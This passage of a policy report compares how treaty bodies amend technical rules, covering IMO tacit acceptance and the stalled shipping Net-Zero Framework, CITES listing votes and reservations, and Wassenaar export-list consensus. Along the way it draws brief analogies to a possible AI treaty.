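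Under SOLAS, a permanent objection has worse consequences for a government's ships than a temporary exemption. Ships carry certificates to show that they meet the convention's standards, and foreign ports normally have to honour them. If a government objects to a change, the governments that accepted it no longer have to honour its ships' certificates on that subject, but they must still honour them if it only takes a temporary exemption. A government that needs more time to update its law therefore has a good reason to take a year's exemption instead of objecting.

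The last row of the table became important in 2025. Under SOLAS, the committee must use tacit acceptance for most of the annex. Under MARPOL, when the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can decide to require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half the world's tonnage. The amendment then binds only the parties that accept it. Article 16 sets no special majority for this decision, so a simple majority would presumably be enough.

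In a treaty with 100 parties, 34 governments can block a change to an annex under either procedure. Under tacit acceptance they have to object, but under explicit acceptance, where 67 governments must accept the change, they can block it by doing nothing, which is much more likely to happen.

### How the procedure has worked

IMO says that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Under the default period in SOLAS, they would take 30 months, so the safety committee must often be using its power to shorten that period.

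Objections seem to be rare for routine changes. The University of Oregon's database of environmental treaties records none to three amendments to MARPOL. *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* changed an appendix to the garbage rules and took effect on 1 August 2005. *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)* changed a scheme for inspecting tankers in 2014, and *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978* changed the criteria for harmful packaged goods in 2016. Three amendments are a small sample, and none of them was likely to upset anyone. But they fit *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), in which the shipowners' association BIMCO describes a committee that is always adjusting MARPOL's text, usually without controversy.

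Governments that miss the deadline to object are bound in the same way as those that read the amendment and approved of it, so a lack of objections does not prove that every government agreed. In *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, Abashidze (2025), a maritime lawyer in Georgia, defends tacit acceptance as a valid form of consent but also relays the criticism that it is hard on states with small administrations. They have to follow a steady stream of technical changes and object in time to any that harm them.

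The procedure has also handled expensive changes. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of crude oil. The next year the US Congress passed a law that would require tankers in American waters to have double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. IMO's members then worked on a worldwide rule, and on 6 March 1992 the MEPC adopted two new regulations in MARPOL's oil annex, one for new tankers and one for those already at sea. Larger new tankers would need a double hull or a design that IMO accepted as equally protective. The regulations entered into force 16 months later, on 6 July 1993.

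The United States had started the push for double hulls, but it used the opt-out in Article 16 and declared that the regulations would need its express approval. This let it keep its own law, which was stricter in some respects and differed from the regulations on several points, including which alternative designs were acceptable. The opt-out did little harm because American law already required double hulls, and it did not delay the rule for any other country.

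### A charge on emissions

In 2023 IMO's members agreed to aim for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their main plan for doing so. From 2028, ships above 5,000 gross tons would have to cut their emissions per unit of energy used, following two sets of targets, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed its targets would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far it fell short, while a ship that did better would earn credits it could sell. The money from the units would go into a fund for clean fuels and for developing countries.

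IMO (2025) describes the framework as a new chapter in a revised Annex VI, the annex on air pollution. This placement mattered because, under Article 16, a new chapter in an existing annex can take effect by tacit acceptance, while a whole new annex always needs explicit acceptance. *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, by the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, reports that Annex VI already had more than 100 parties with 97% of the world's tonnage. If the chapter took effect, it would bind almost the whole industry at once.

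The MEPC approved the draft in April 2025. Consensus failed, and Saudi Arabia then called for a vote, according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025). The draft passed by 63 votes to 16, with the European Union's members, China, India, Brazil and Japan in favour, according to *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year* in the trade magazine Professional Mariner. That is 80% of the votes cast, well above the two thirds that adoption would require, but it overstated the support. BIMCO notes that many states with strong views abstained and that the United States was not at the meeting.

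The United States spent the next six months campaigning against the framework. In August, four cabinet secretaries called for its defeat in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, days before the vote on adoption, three of them said the government was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the framework (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, Bloomberg). According to Professional Mariner, Washington also threatened tariffs and sanctions, especially against developing countries, and many of their delegates described this as bullying.

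The United States could have opted out individually, as it had in 1992. One likely reason it did not settle for that is that foreign ships carry most American trade and would have paid the charge whether or not the United States accepted the rule. To avoid the costs, it had to stop the framework for everyone.

### The dispute over silence

The MEPC met in London from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. On the second day, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance. According to *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, the United States and Saudi Arabia said that this slower procedure suited a proposal that divided members so deeply and could raise the cost of trade. The American delegation called explicit acceptance a "simple way to forestall those concerns" and accused the framework's supporters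 of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate.

Most of the countries that spoke, including Denmark, Canada, Australia and Kenya, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. They said that the framework's drafters had always assumed it and that no one had questioned it until that day. They also worried about the effect on later rules. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and according to IMO's website, most amendments that required it never entered into force. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned of uncertainty lasting years or even decades. China had backed the framework the day before but now seemed to favour explicit acceptance.

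The text also contained fixed dates, starting soon after the 16 months would have run out. BIMCO thought that if acceptance took longer, some duties might apply to a period before the rules were in force. Switching procedures would therefore have meant rewriting the framework as well as delaying it.

The American request was legally sound, because Article 16 gives the committee this choice for any change to an annex. The United States described the change as a way to calm fears, but the supporters' strongest argument was that it would have let governments stop the framework without voting against it or objecting in writing. That would have been especially useful to governments under American pressure, because a minister who did not want to anger either Washington or Brussels could have left the acceptance form unsent.

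The opponents' objection to the framework's content was stronger. MARPOL's annexes mostly regulate how ships are operated, built and equipped. The framework would also have collected large sums and passed them to a new fund, which several states argued during the negotiations was beyond the convention's scope. According to BIMCO, IMO's legal division advised that MARPOL could contain such a measure if the states party to it decided to include it. That advice removes a legal obstacle but doesn't give an unwilling state a reason to agree.

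Some governments also disliked how much the framework left open. *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*, by the American law firm King & Spalding, describes a concern that it left important future rules to IMO's secretariat without enough control by states. Later guidelines would settle how to spend the money and who would decide, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. A state that stayed silent would have accepted an obligation to pay before knowing either. This is a more serious problem for tacit acceptance than the cost. The double-hull rules were expensive too, but governments could see from the text what shipowners would have to build.

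An AI treaty could have the same problem. States might let a committee lower a compute threshold by tacit acceptance, because they would know from the start that it would change. If the committee used the same annex to add a fee on large training runs, states could fairly say that they had never agreed to be taxed that way.

### The vote to adjourn

The committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, concluded that a majority wanted to keep tacit acceptance, but passed the matter to a drafting group. LISCR reports that the group left both procedures in the text as options. The committee nearly voted on them, and sources told Lloyd's List that a vote could endanger the framework.

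It never took place, because on the last day Singapore proposed postponing the session for a year, Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the motion passed by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions. Bureau Veritas, a French company that certifies ships, thought the challenge to tacit acceptance had made the divide among delegates clear.

Tacit acceptance could not save the framework, because it begins only after the committee has adopted a text. Even if all 63 of the April supporters had voted for adoption, 32 votes against would have blocked it. The 57 votes for delay show how weak the framework's support had become, although not all were votes against it, since some delegates wanted more time to find a consensus. Opponents could use a simple majority to stop the meeting in an afternoon, instead of gathering objections from a third of the parties over ten months.

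The adjournment also held up three uncontroversial measures in the revised annex, including limits on exhaust pollution in the north-east Atlantic. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected a government to propose them again separately. Russia's first Novichok package had also failed in 2019 because its proposals were bundled together.

If the committee had adopted the framework on schedule, it would have entered into force in March 2027. BIMCO gives late 2027, which does not fit the 16 months. Adoption a year later would have moved the date to 1 March 2028 at the earliest, according to *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* by the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV.

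### Still no adoption in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the United States asked the MEPC to drop the framework and never resume the postponed session. Ships & Ports' *US Pushes IMO to Scrap Net Zero Plan as Global Divisions Deepen* reports that Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia and five other countries argued in a separate paper that the framework lacked the necessary consensus.

The spring meeting nevertheless went better for the framework than the one in October. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, a paper by University College London's Shipping and Oceans Research Group, counts 59 states that accepted the framework as the basis for further work. Five of them had voted for the adjournment, and ten had abstained or taken no position. A rival plan from Argentina and others, with a fuel standard but no charge or fund, had 24 supporters, and one from Japan had seven. The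 paper rightly describes this as a clear majority for the framework. But 59 votes are enough for adoption only if no more than 29 states vote against, and many governments had not said what they would do.

A working group met in London in late November but could not agree on a text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and produced a summary, but some states objected even to formally recognising it, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Several delegations also revived the argument about scope, now saying that any scheme with mandatory contributions fell outside Annex VI, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports.

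This argument has some basis in Article 16, which says that a change to an annex must relate to the substance of that annex and be consistent with the convention's main articles. Supporters can answer that a charge on emissions is a way of reducing air pollution, which is the subject of Annex VI, and the legal division's advice supports them. If states accepted the opponents' argument, they would have to put the charge in a new annex or a separate treaty. A new annex needs explicit acceptance under Article 16, so the opponents would get what the United States asked for in October 2025 without having to win a vote on procedure.

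The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026. IMO had kept the final day free to resume the postponed session. The committee could adopt the framework only at that session, because IMO had circulated the text for it. Instead, the committee used the day to continue negotiating in its regular meeting, and put off adoption for the second time. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, blames a handful of countries and says that most still supported the framework's basic design (*Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission had again threatened sanctions, this time on the ships and cargo of states that backed the effort.

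The committee did agree on a three-page outline for a new text. The text would start with a single set of targets and later split it in two, but the outline doesn't specify when, or how strict the targets would be. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), from the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes a further change, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Companies that missed their targets could invest in projects to cut shipping emissions, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate told Carbon Brief that no one really knew how this would work.

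IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules would need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable because IMO cannot enforce its conventions and relies on governments to inspect ships and punish violations. A government that was bound only because it had missed the deadline to object, or had lost the vote, might do very little to enforce the rules.

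But Article 16 requires only two thirds of the votes. A committee that will not vote without broad agreement has moved a long way towards requiring consensus, which gives opponents more influence than the treaty does. Island states had wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions and already saw the framework as a compromise. Tonga warned that the new outline only postpones the main disputes to the next meeting.

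The committee will discuss the new text on 8 April 2027 and meet again from 11 to 14 October, and the postponed session could resume the following week. If members settle the text in April, there will be just enough time to circulate it for six months before the October meeting. Adoption in October 2027 would allow entry into force around February 2029, in line with the current plan for the rules to take effect in 2029 and the first compliance period to start in January 2030. Adoption would be two years late, a delay longer than the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes.

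## Listing species under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) controls cross-border trade in more than 40,900 species. Its parties change the two main lists by a two-thirds vote, usually every three years, and a party can exempt itself from a change by sending a letter within 90 days. Unlike an amendment to the shipping rules, a listing still applies to the other parties no matter how many object.

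### What each appendix does

CITES entered into force in 1975 and has 185 parties. Its three lists, called appendices, put different conditions on trade.

| Appendix | Which species | What trade requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Species in danger of extinction that trade affects or may affect | An export permit and an import permit, and the importer may not use the specimen mainly for commercial purposes | Okapi |
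| II | Species that unregulated trade could endanger, and species that look like them | An export permit, which the exporting country may issue only if its scientific authority finds that the export will not harm the species' survival | Two-toed sloths |
| III | Species that one country protects at home and wants other countries' help with | An export permit from that country, or a certificate of origin from any other | *Conophytum*, a group of small South African succulents |

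The parties can also annotate an entry to narrow what it covers or add a limit. For example, an annotation can exempt finished medicines made from a plant or set a zero export quota for wild-caught animals. A zero quota makes an Appendix II listing nearly as strict as Appendix I for commercial trade in wild specimens.

### From proposal to listing

Under Article XV of CITES (1973), a change to Appendix I or II normally goes through five steps:

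1. A party sends its proposal to the Secretariat at least 150 days before a meeting of the Conference of the Parties.
2. The Secretariat consults the other parties and interested bodies, and sends everyone the responses at least 30 days before the meeting.
3. The conference adopts the proposal if two thirds of the parties voting for or against it are in favour. Abstentions do not count.
4. For 90 days after the meeting, any party can enter a reservation by writing to Switzerland, the depositary.
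5. The change then enters into force for every party without a reservation. The treaty treats a party with one as a non-party for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation.

The twentieth CITES conference met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 24 November to 5 December 2025. The deadline for proposals was 27 June, according to CITES's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025), and the Secretariat asked for comments by 25 September. Changes take effect 90 days after the meeting unless the parties agree to a delay, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026), so the effective date was 5 March 2026. That was 251 days after the proposal deadline, less than half the time it took to add the first Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules. But a government that missed the June deadline has to wait for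 the next conference, in Panama in 2028.

The conference can postpone a listing to give governments and traders more time. In Samarkand it delayed the entries for several frogs and sharks by 18 months. In a 2023 essay for the convention's fiftieth anniversary, John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES Secretariat, and the Chinese conservationist Jinfeng Zhou call postponement a "rather blunt tool" that the parties increasingly use. They note that some question a 24-month delay when the conference meets every three years.

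### Changes between meetings

Article XV also has a postal procedure, so an urgent listing doesn't have to wait for a conference. The Secretariat circulates the proposal and its recommendations, and the parties have 60 days to comment. The Secretariat then sends out the replies. If no party objects within 30 days, the change takes effect 90 days later, so the process takes about six months plus the Secretariat's working time.

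If any party objects, the proposal goes to a postal vote. If fewer than half the parties reply within 60 days, the proposal goes to the next conference. Otherwise, the usual two-thirds majority decides. The drafting is slightly untidy, because Article XV allows reservations to changes that pass without objection but sets a period for making them only when a change passes by vote.

The parties seem to use the postal procedure very rarely. The UK government's *Convention on the International Trade in Endangered Species* (2024), an official record of amendments, lists four sets of changes to Appendices I and II, all of which came from conferences between 2013 and 2022. One reason may be the turnout rule, which would now require 93 governments to answer a letter within two months. A state that expects opposition may prefer to wait for the conference, where it can also negotiate.

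Under Article XVI, a party can at any time add a species to Appendix III without a vote, provided it already regulates that species within its own borders. The listing takes effect 90 days after the Secretariat notifies the other parties. The listing state can withdraw it at any time, and other parties can enter a reservation at any time. States can probably accept such an easy procedure because an Appendix III listing requires little of them beyond checking papers at the border and certifying where their own exports came from.

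### Criteria and votes in Samarkand

The parties have used the listing criteria in Resolution Conf. 9.24 since 1994. A species qualifies for Appendix I only if trade affects or may affect it and it has a small population, a small range or a marked decline. The main criterion for Appendix II is that the species needs trade controls to keep it from qualifying for Appendix I. A separate criterion covers look-alikes, species that a customs officer could not easily tell apart from a listed one.

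Outside experts assess proposals against these criteria. They include the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, and TRAFFIC, which monitors wildlife trade. A panel convened by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) assesses proposals on commercially fished species. Delegates therefore have expert advice before they vote, including the recommendations in TRAFFIC's *Briefing Document* (2025). But resolutions are not legally binding, and under Article XV, two thirds of the voting parties can list a species even if it does not meet the criteria.

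Governments submitted 51 proposals for the Samarkand conference. The item-by-item record in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025) shows that the conference adopted 39 and rejected 11, and that South Africa withdrew one. The Swiss Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office (2026) counts 38 adoptions. The changes added 77 species to the appendices, and most of the successful proposals passed without a vote.

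Tajikistan and Israel proposed listing the striped hyena in Appendix I, with support from Algeria, Iran, Kazakhstan and others. Analyses by IUCN and TRAFFIC found too little evidence that the species met the listing criteria, and the EU, the UK, Tanzania and Zambia opposed the proposal for that reason. In a secret ballot in committee, 75 parties voted for it and 47 against, with 13 abstentions. The proposal won 61% of the 122 votes cast but fell short of the required two-thirds majority of 82.

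Several parties later suggested that delegates had not looked closely at the local evidence, which included population studies published only in Russian. On 4 December Tajikistan reopened the debate and proposed Appendix II instead, saying that this would help the countries where hyenas live to collect trade data. The conference agreed by consensus. RVO's *Overview amendments Appendices and annotations* (2026), a Dutch government table, records this as a move from Appendix III, which gives the weakest protection, to Appendix II. A clear majority had been ready to list the hyena in Appendix I despite the experts' doubts, and those doubts kept it off only because of the two-thirds rule.

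The same rule makes it hard to relax controls. Canada and the United States proposed moving the peregrine falcon from Appendix I to Appendix II because its numbers had recovered. BirdLife International, a conservation group, told the committee that current data still pointed to a species of least concern, the Red List's lowest category of risk. *CITES CoP20 Highlights* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the committee still rejected the move by 74 votes to 61. Some opponents thought the global data were insufficient, and others may have wanted to be cautious. A species can stay on a list after the scientific case for listing it has weakened, because removing it takes as large a majority as adding it.

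A single vote can decide whether a proposal passes. The EU proposed listing guggul, a shrub whose resin is used in traditional medicines and incense. Among the countries where it grows, India and Oman objected and Pakistan was in favour. The first vote was 69 to 42, with 17 abstentions, according to the daily report by Harris and colleagues for 26 November, and so fell short of the required two-thirds. On the last day Pakistan and the EU offered an annotation exempting finished products packaged for retail sale, and the listing passed by 79 to 39. With 118 votes cast, 79 was the minimum needed. A British proposal to assess how parties apply the look-alike criterion had failed on 26 November by 79 to 40.

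### Species that wait years for a listing

Scientists often identify a threat from trade long before the parties act on it. The main evidence is Frank and Wilcove's *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (*Science*, 2019). They checked whether CITES covered each of 958 species that the Red List identified as threatened by international trade, and how long protection had taken.

They found that 28% of the species had no CITES protection, according to the University of Chicago, where Frank works. In 62% of cases, the species had waited up to 19 years for a listing or were still waiting after up to 24, though a typical wait was shorter. The most threatened species fared no better than the rest. But CITES had protected 36% of the species before the Red List identified the threat, according to European Scientist's *Delays in wildlife trade bans are placing hundreds of species at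 risk*, presumably because governments can act on their own trade records without waiting for an assessment.

The parties would hold about six conferences in 19 years, so the treaty's procedure cannot explain a wait that long. Some proposals fail, but much of the delay probably comes before any government makes one. Neither the Secretariat nor IUCN can propose a species. The Novichok agents likewise stayed unlisted for years because no government had proposed them. According to Princeton University's *Research Briefs* (2019), Frank and Wilcove want governments to clear the backlog by voting promptly on every Red List species threatened by trade. A government would still have to be willing to propose each species.

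Later work has looked more at coverage than at delay. In *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023) developed a way to identify species likely to be threatened specifically by international trade. They found 2,211, of which CITES covered 1,307 (59%). The uncovered share, 41%, is larger than the 28% in Frank and Wilcove's study, but the two studies chose their species differently, so the figures do not show that the gap has grown.

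There is a legal objection to any comparison of this kind. *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* (2026) argues that CITES is mainly a trade agreement, so nobody should expect its appendices to match a list of extinction risks. Export permits do not help a frog that is dying out because farmers are draining its ponds. This is a good reason not to list every threatened species, but it has less force against Frank and Wilcove, who counted only species for which trade was a recorded threat.

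### The dispute over reservations

Scanlon and Zhou think states accept majority votes in return for the right to enter reservations. They consider voting a strength of CITES and think most listings of sharks and timber trees would have failed without it. At the 2022 conference in Panama, the parties listed the requiem sharks, a large family that includes the blue shark, by 88 votes to 29 with 17 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 184 parties at the time voted in favour. If a treaty bound the losing side to such results, some members might leave, or proposals might not get enough votes to pass.

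In practice, most outvoted states accept the result. Only Indonesia, Japan, Palau, Thailand and Yemen entered reservations on some or all of the requiem sharks, according to CITES's *Reservations with respect to the amendments to the Appendices of the Convention* (2023). Opposition can also fade. The parties rejected a proposal on hammerhead sharks in 2010, narrowly adopted a revised one in 2013, and listed more hammerheads by consensus in 2022.

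But the few states that opt out may be the ones whose trade matters most. When Japan entered reservations on several sharks in 2013, the Pew Charitable Trusts objected in *Japan Bows Out of International Trade Agreement to Protect Threatened Sharks* (2013) that Japan would no longer have to issue permits for them or follow the other CITES rules. The fin whale, an Appendix I species, is a clearer example. Iceland and Japan both have reservations on it, according to CITES's *Reservations* (2025). Iceland hunts fin whales and has sold the meat to Japan, and since both count as non-parties for that species, the ban on commercial trade does not apply to either.

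A reservation is less useful when only one side of a trade has one. A party that imports from a non-party must still require documents comparable to CITES permits, so an exporter with a reservation cannot freely sell to the rest of the world. Japan said in 2023 that it would voluntarily follow the export permit procedures for blue sharks despite its reservation. It objected to the listing itself, saying the FAO panel had found that the species did not meet the criteria, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan calls listing blue sharks as look-alikes "irrational and unscientific". An opt-out from a limit on AI training would not have this check, because a company can train a model entirely within one country, with no importing state to require documents.

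Many reservations are temporary. In Samarkand the parties set zero export quotas for wild-caught giant guitarfishes and wedgefishes, two families of rays with valuable fins. IUCN had rated nearly all of these species critically endangered in 2019. Opponents said that the evidence for the wedgefish quota was insufficient and that the guitarfish quota amounted to an Appendix I listing. The quotas passed by 105 votes to 23 for the guitarfishes and 118 to 20 for the wedgefishes. Indonesia, which catches more sharks and rays than any other country, then entered a reservation on both. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Réserves à l'égard des amendements à l'Annexe II par l'Indonésie* (2026) reports that Indonesia wanted time to prepare. The reservation lapses on 5 December 2027. Two years is reasonable for changing fishing and export rules, though long for species that are critically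 endangered.

Canada uses reservations when its domestic law is not ready for new CITES listings, a delay like the one it had with the chemical weapons schedules. After the 2019 conference it entered a reservation on every change to Appendices I and II and kept it for about 13 months, until its law was ready, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Withdrawal of reservations by Canada* (2021). It did the same for 25 months after the 2022 conference, according to the department's notice of March 2025. Canada was not in breach of the treaty during these periods, but the new listings did not bind it. The EU was also late after the Samarkand conference, putting the changes into its own law only from 29 June 2026, almost four months after they took effect internationally, according to Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Neue CITES-Handelsvorschriften ab dem 29. Juni 2026 in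 Kraft* (2026).

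## Updating the Wassenaar export-control lists by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 governments about which weapons and technologies companies should need a licence to export. Its members update two common lists every year, and any member can block a change. Since 2022 Russia has blocked the addition of several new technologies, and other members have responded by controlling exports of those technologies under their own laws.

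### Lists without a treaty

The arrangement dates from 1996. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American non-proliferation group, describes it as a voluntary association that is not based on a treaty and has no formal way to enforce compliance. The WTO calls its decisions politically binding, meaning a government that ignores one may displease the other members but does not break international law. No state has to ratify a change to the lists.

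The Munitions List covers items designed for military use, and the dual-use list covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and encryption. Many entries contain a technical limit, like the one on computer performance, which members have raised repeatedly. A company can still export a listed item if its own government grants a licence.

The Wassenaar lists bind companies only through national or EU law. The EU copies the dual-use list into an annex of its export regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. Britain amends its rules through regulations that ministers put before Parliament.

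During the Cold War, a smaller group called CoCom restricted exports to communist countries, and any member could veto another's sale. Wassenaar's members gave up that power, as the Arms Control Association notes, but they still decide the lists by consensus. Russia can therefore keep quantum computers off the common list, but Spain can still require a licence to export them.

### A year in Vienna

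Member governments propose changes, normally early in the year. *Revising export control lists* (2018) describes the work behind such changes as complex and involving all levels of government. The Experts Group, made up of specialists from the member states, then examines the proposals in Vienna. Under the arrangement's published criteria, the specialists consider whether non-member countries can supply the item, whether governments could control its export effectively, and whether the list entry can be clear and objective.

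The Experts Group sends its recommendations to the plenary, a meeting of all members usually held in December. If no member objects, the plenary adopts the changes, and the secretariat publishes the new lists almost at once. In 2025 it did so the day after the meeting, according to the University of Liège's export-control newsletter (ESU 2025).

An objection blocks a proposed change for that year. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, Wassenaar has no later vote that can override the objection. The sponsor can only try again the next year or persuade the objecting government in the meantime. Updates also depend on the meetings taking place. In 2020 the pandemic forced the members to cancel theirs, so the 2019 lists stayed in force for another year.

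### Two delays for one item

In December 2024 the members agreed to control technology for producing metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). Members keep their proposals confidential, so we don't know when this one was submitted. On the usual timetable it would have been early in 2024, so the first delay, the time needed to reach agreement, would have been roughly nine months or more.

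The second delay began when the plenary ended on 5 December 2024. The European Commission adopted an updated EU list on 8 September 2025, waited two months for possible objections, and published it on 14 November. The list took effect the next day, 345 days after the agreement in Vienna. Most of that time, 277 days, passed before the Commission adopted the text. The EU replaces its entire list about once a year, in a 251-page document that also includes decisions from groups dealing with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological exports, so a finished entry has to wait for everything else.

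The next round of updates was no faster. On 4 December 2025 the members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from the list because they no longer considered them militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The EU's next update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the software company AEB. The British regulations were due to follow on 1 December, according to a government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Exporters in Europe presumably still needed licences for these goods for almost a year after their governments had agreed to stop controlling them.

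Unlike changes to the chemical weapons schedules, changes to Wassenaar's lists can take effect on different dates in different member states, so a company in one may need a licence months before its competitor in another.

### The entry on intrusion software

Around 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the plenary added controls on surveillance tools, including an entry on "intrusion software".

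Under the definition, intrusion software had to be designed to avoid detection or to defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or make another program carry out instructions from outside. The drafters listed the systems and programs used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Listing the software might have meant that anyone crossing a border with an infected laptop needed a licence.

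Security researchers objected that defenders rely on the same techniques. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a browser made in California. To show the flaw is serious, the researcher writes a program that exploits it and emails the company an explanation of how the program works. The program meets both parts of the definition, so the explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing it to California is an export.

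The dual-use list already exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Under the public-domain exemption, someone who published a flaw would have needed no licence, but the exemption was of little use to responsible researchers, who keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it.

The dispute became public in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the entry into American law. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Later that year, legal concerns about the controls led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers were to demonstrate new flaws. Some of the trouble arose because the American draft was stricter than the common text required. EU countries had applied the same entry since the end of 2014 with less protest, probably because their licensing offices read it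 more narrowly. *Revising export control lists* finds that companies, regulators, academics and other states always interpret the lists differently.

In March 2016 the US government accepted that the members would have to renegotiate the entry, according to NTI. The government added security researchers to its delegation, but the plenary that December agreed on only minor changes. The main correction came in December 2017, when the members exempted technology exchanged to report and fix a flaw or to respond to an attack. They also narrowed the software entry from programs that communicate with intrusion software to programs that command and control it, and excluded ordinary tools for updating software.

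Correcting the entry took four years, even though few governments can have wanted it to apply to people fixing browsers. Under consensus, a single state can block a bad entry, but it can also block the correction of one already on the list. The United States was able to leave the entry out of its own law, which a binding treaty would not have allowed. It applied the corrected version only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and added its own exception for many cybersecurity exports.

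### What Russia has blocked

Russia is a founding member of the arrangement. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it has vetoed additions to the lists of Wassenaar and two similar groups, according to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They write that several major Wassenaar proposals have failed since then. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (3D printing), and some later adopted these controls outside the arrangement.

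The veto has not stopped all work on the lists, as the public record of the four plenaries since the invasion shows.

| Plenary | Changes that the members announced |
|---|---|
| 30 November to 1 December 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion |
| 30 November 2023 | New controls on high-performance electronic equipment, and clearer entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption |
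| 4 to 5 December 2024 | New controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and metal-powder technology, and clearer entries on submersibles, directed-energy weapons and a semiconductor material |
| 3 to 4 December 2025 | Updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the two removals |

Russia's obstruction was therefore selective. In 2024 it allowed a control on technology for making metal powders for 3D printers, while broader proposals on the printers themselves failed. The 2025 statement lists updates, clarifications and removals but no wholly new control. This may mean that members can agree on less than before, though one year is too little evidence to be sure. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

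The other members cannot easily remove Russia, because expelling a state also requires consensus. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarizes an analysis of a possible "Wassenaar minus one" by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Russia would not vote for its own removal. According to the analysis, there is also little chance that it will leave, because membership brings status and lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests. This may also explain why Russia does not block everything, since its veto is useful only while the other members still use the lists.

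There are other difficulties besides Russia. Bromley and Maletta note that additions can take a long time even without a veto, and that the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

### National lists

Since the common list binds nobody directly, governments that wanted the blocked controls could adopt them alone. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) gives the examples of Spain, which controlled exports of quantum computers and 3D-printing equipment from May 2023, and the Netherlands, which followed in June with equipment for making semiconductors. Seven EU countries eventually had national lists covering emerging technologies, according to *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Outside the EU, New Zealand added national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing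 in October 2025.

A national list is easy to get around in the EU because there are no internal customs borders. The European Commission gives the example of a Spanish company that cannot export a product from Spain to a country outside the EU. The company can sell the product to a customer in a member state without the same control, and the customer can legally export it from there. EU law lets member states apply one another's national controls but does not require them to, and some lack the domestic legal power to do so. The Commission also found no public record of which controls applied where.

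### The EU's update of September 2025

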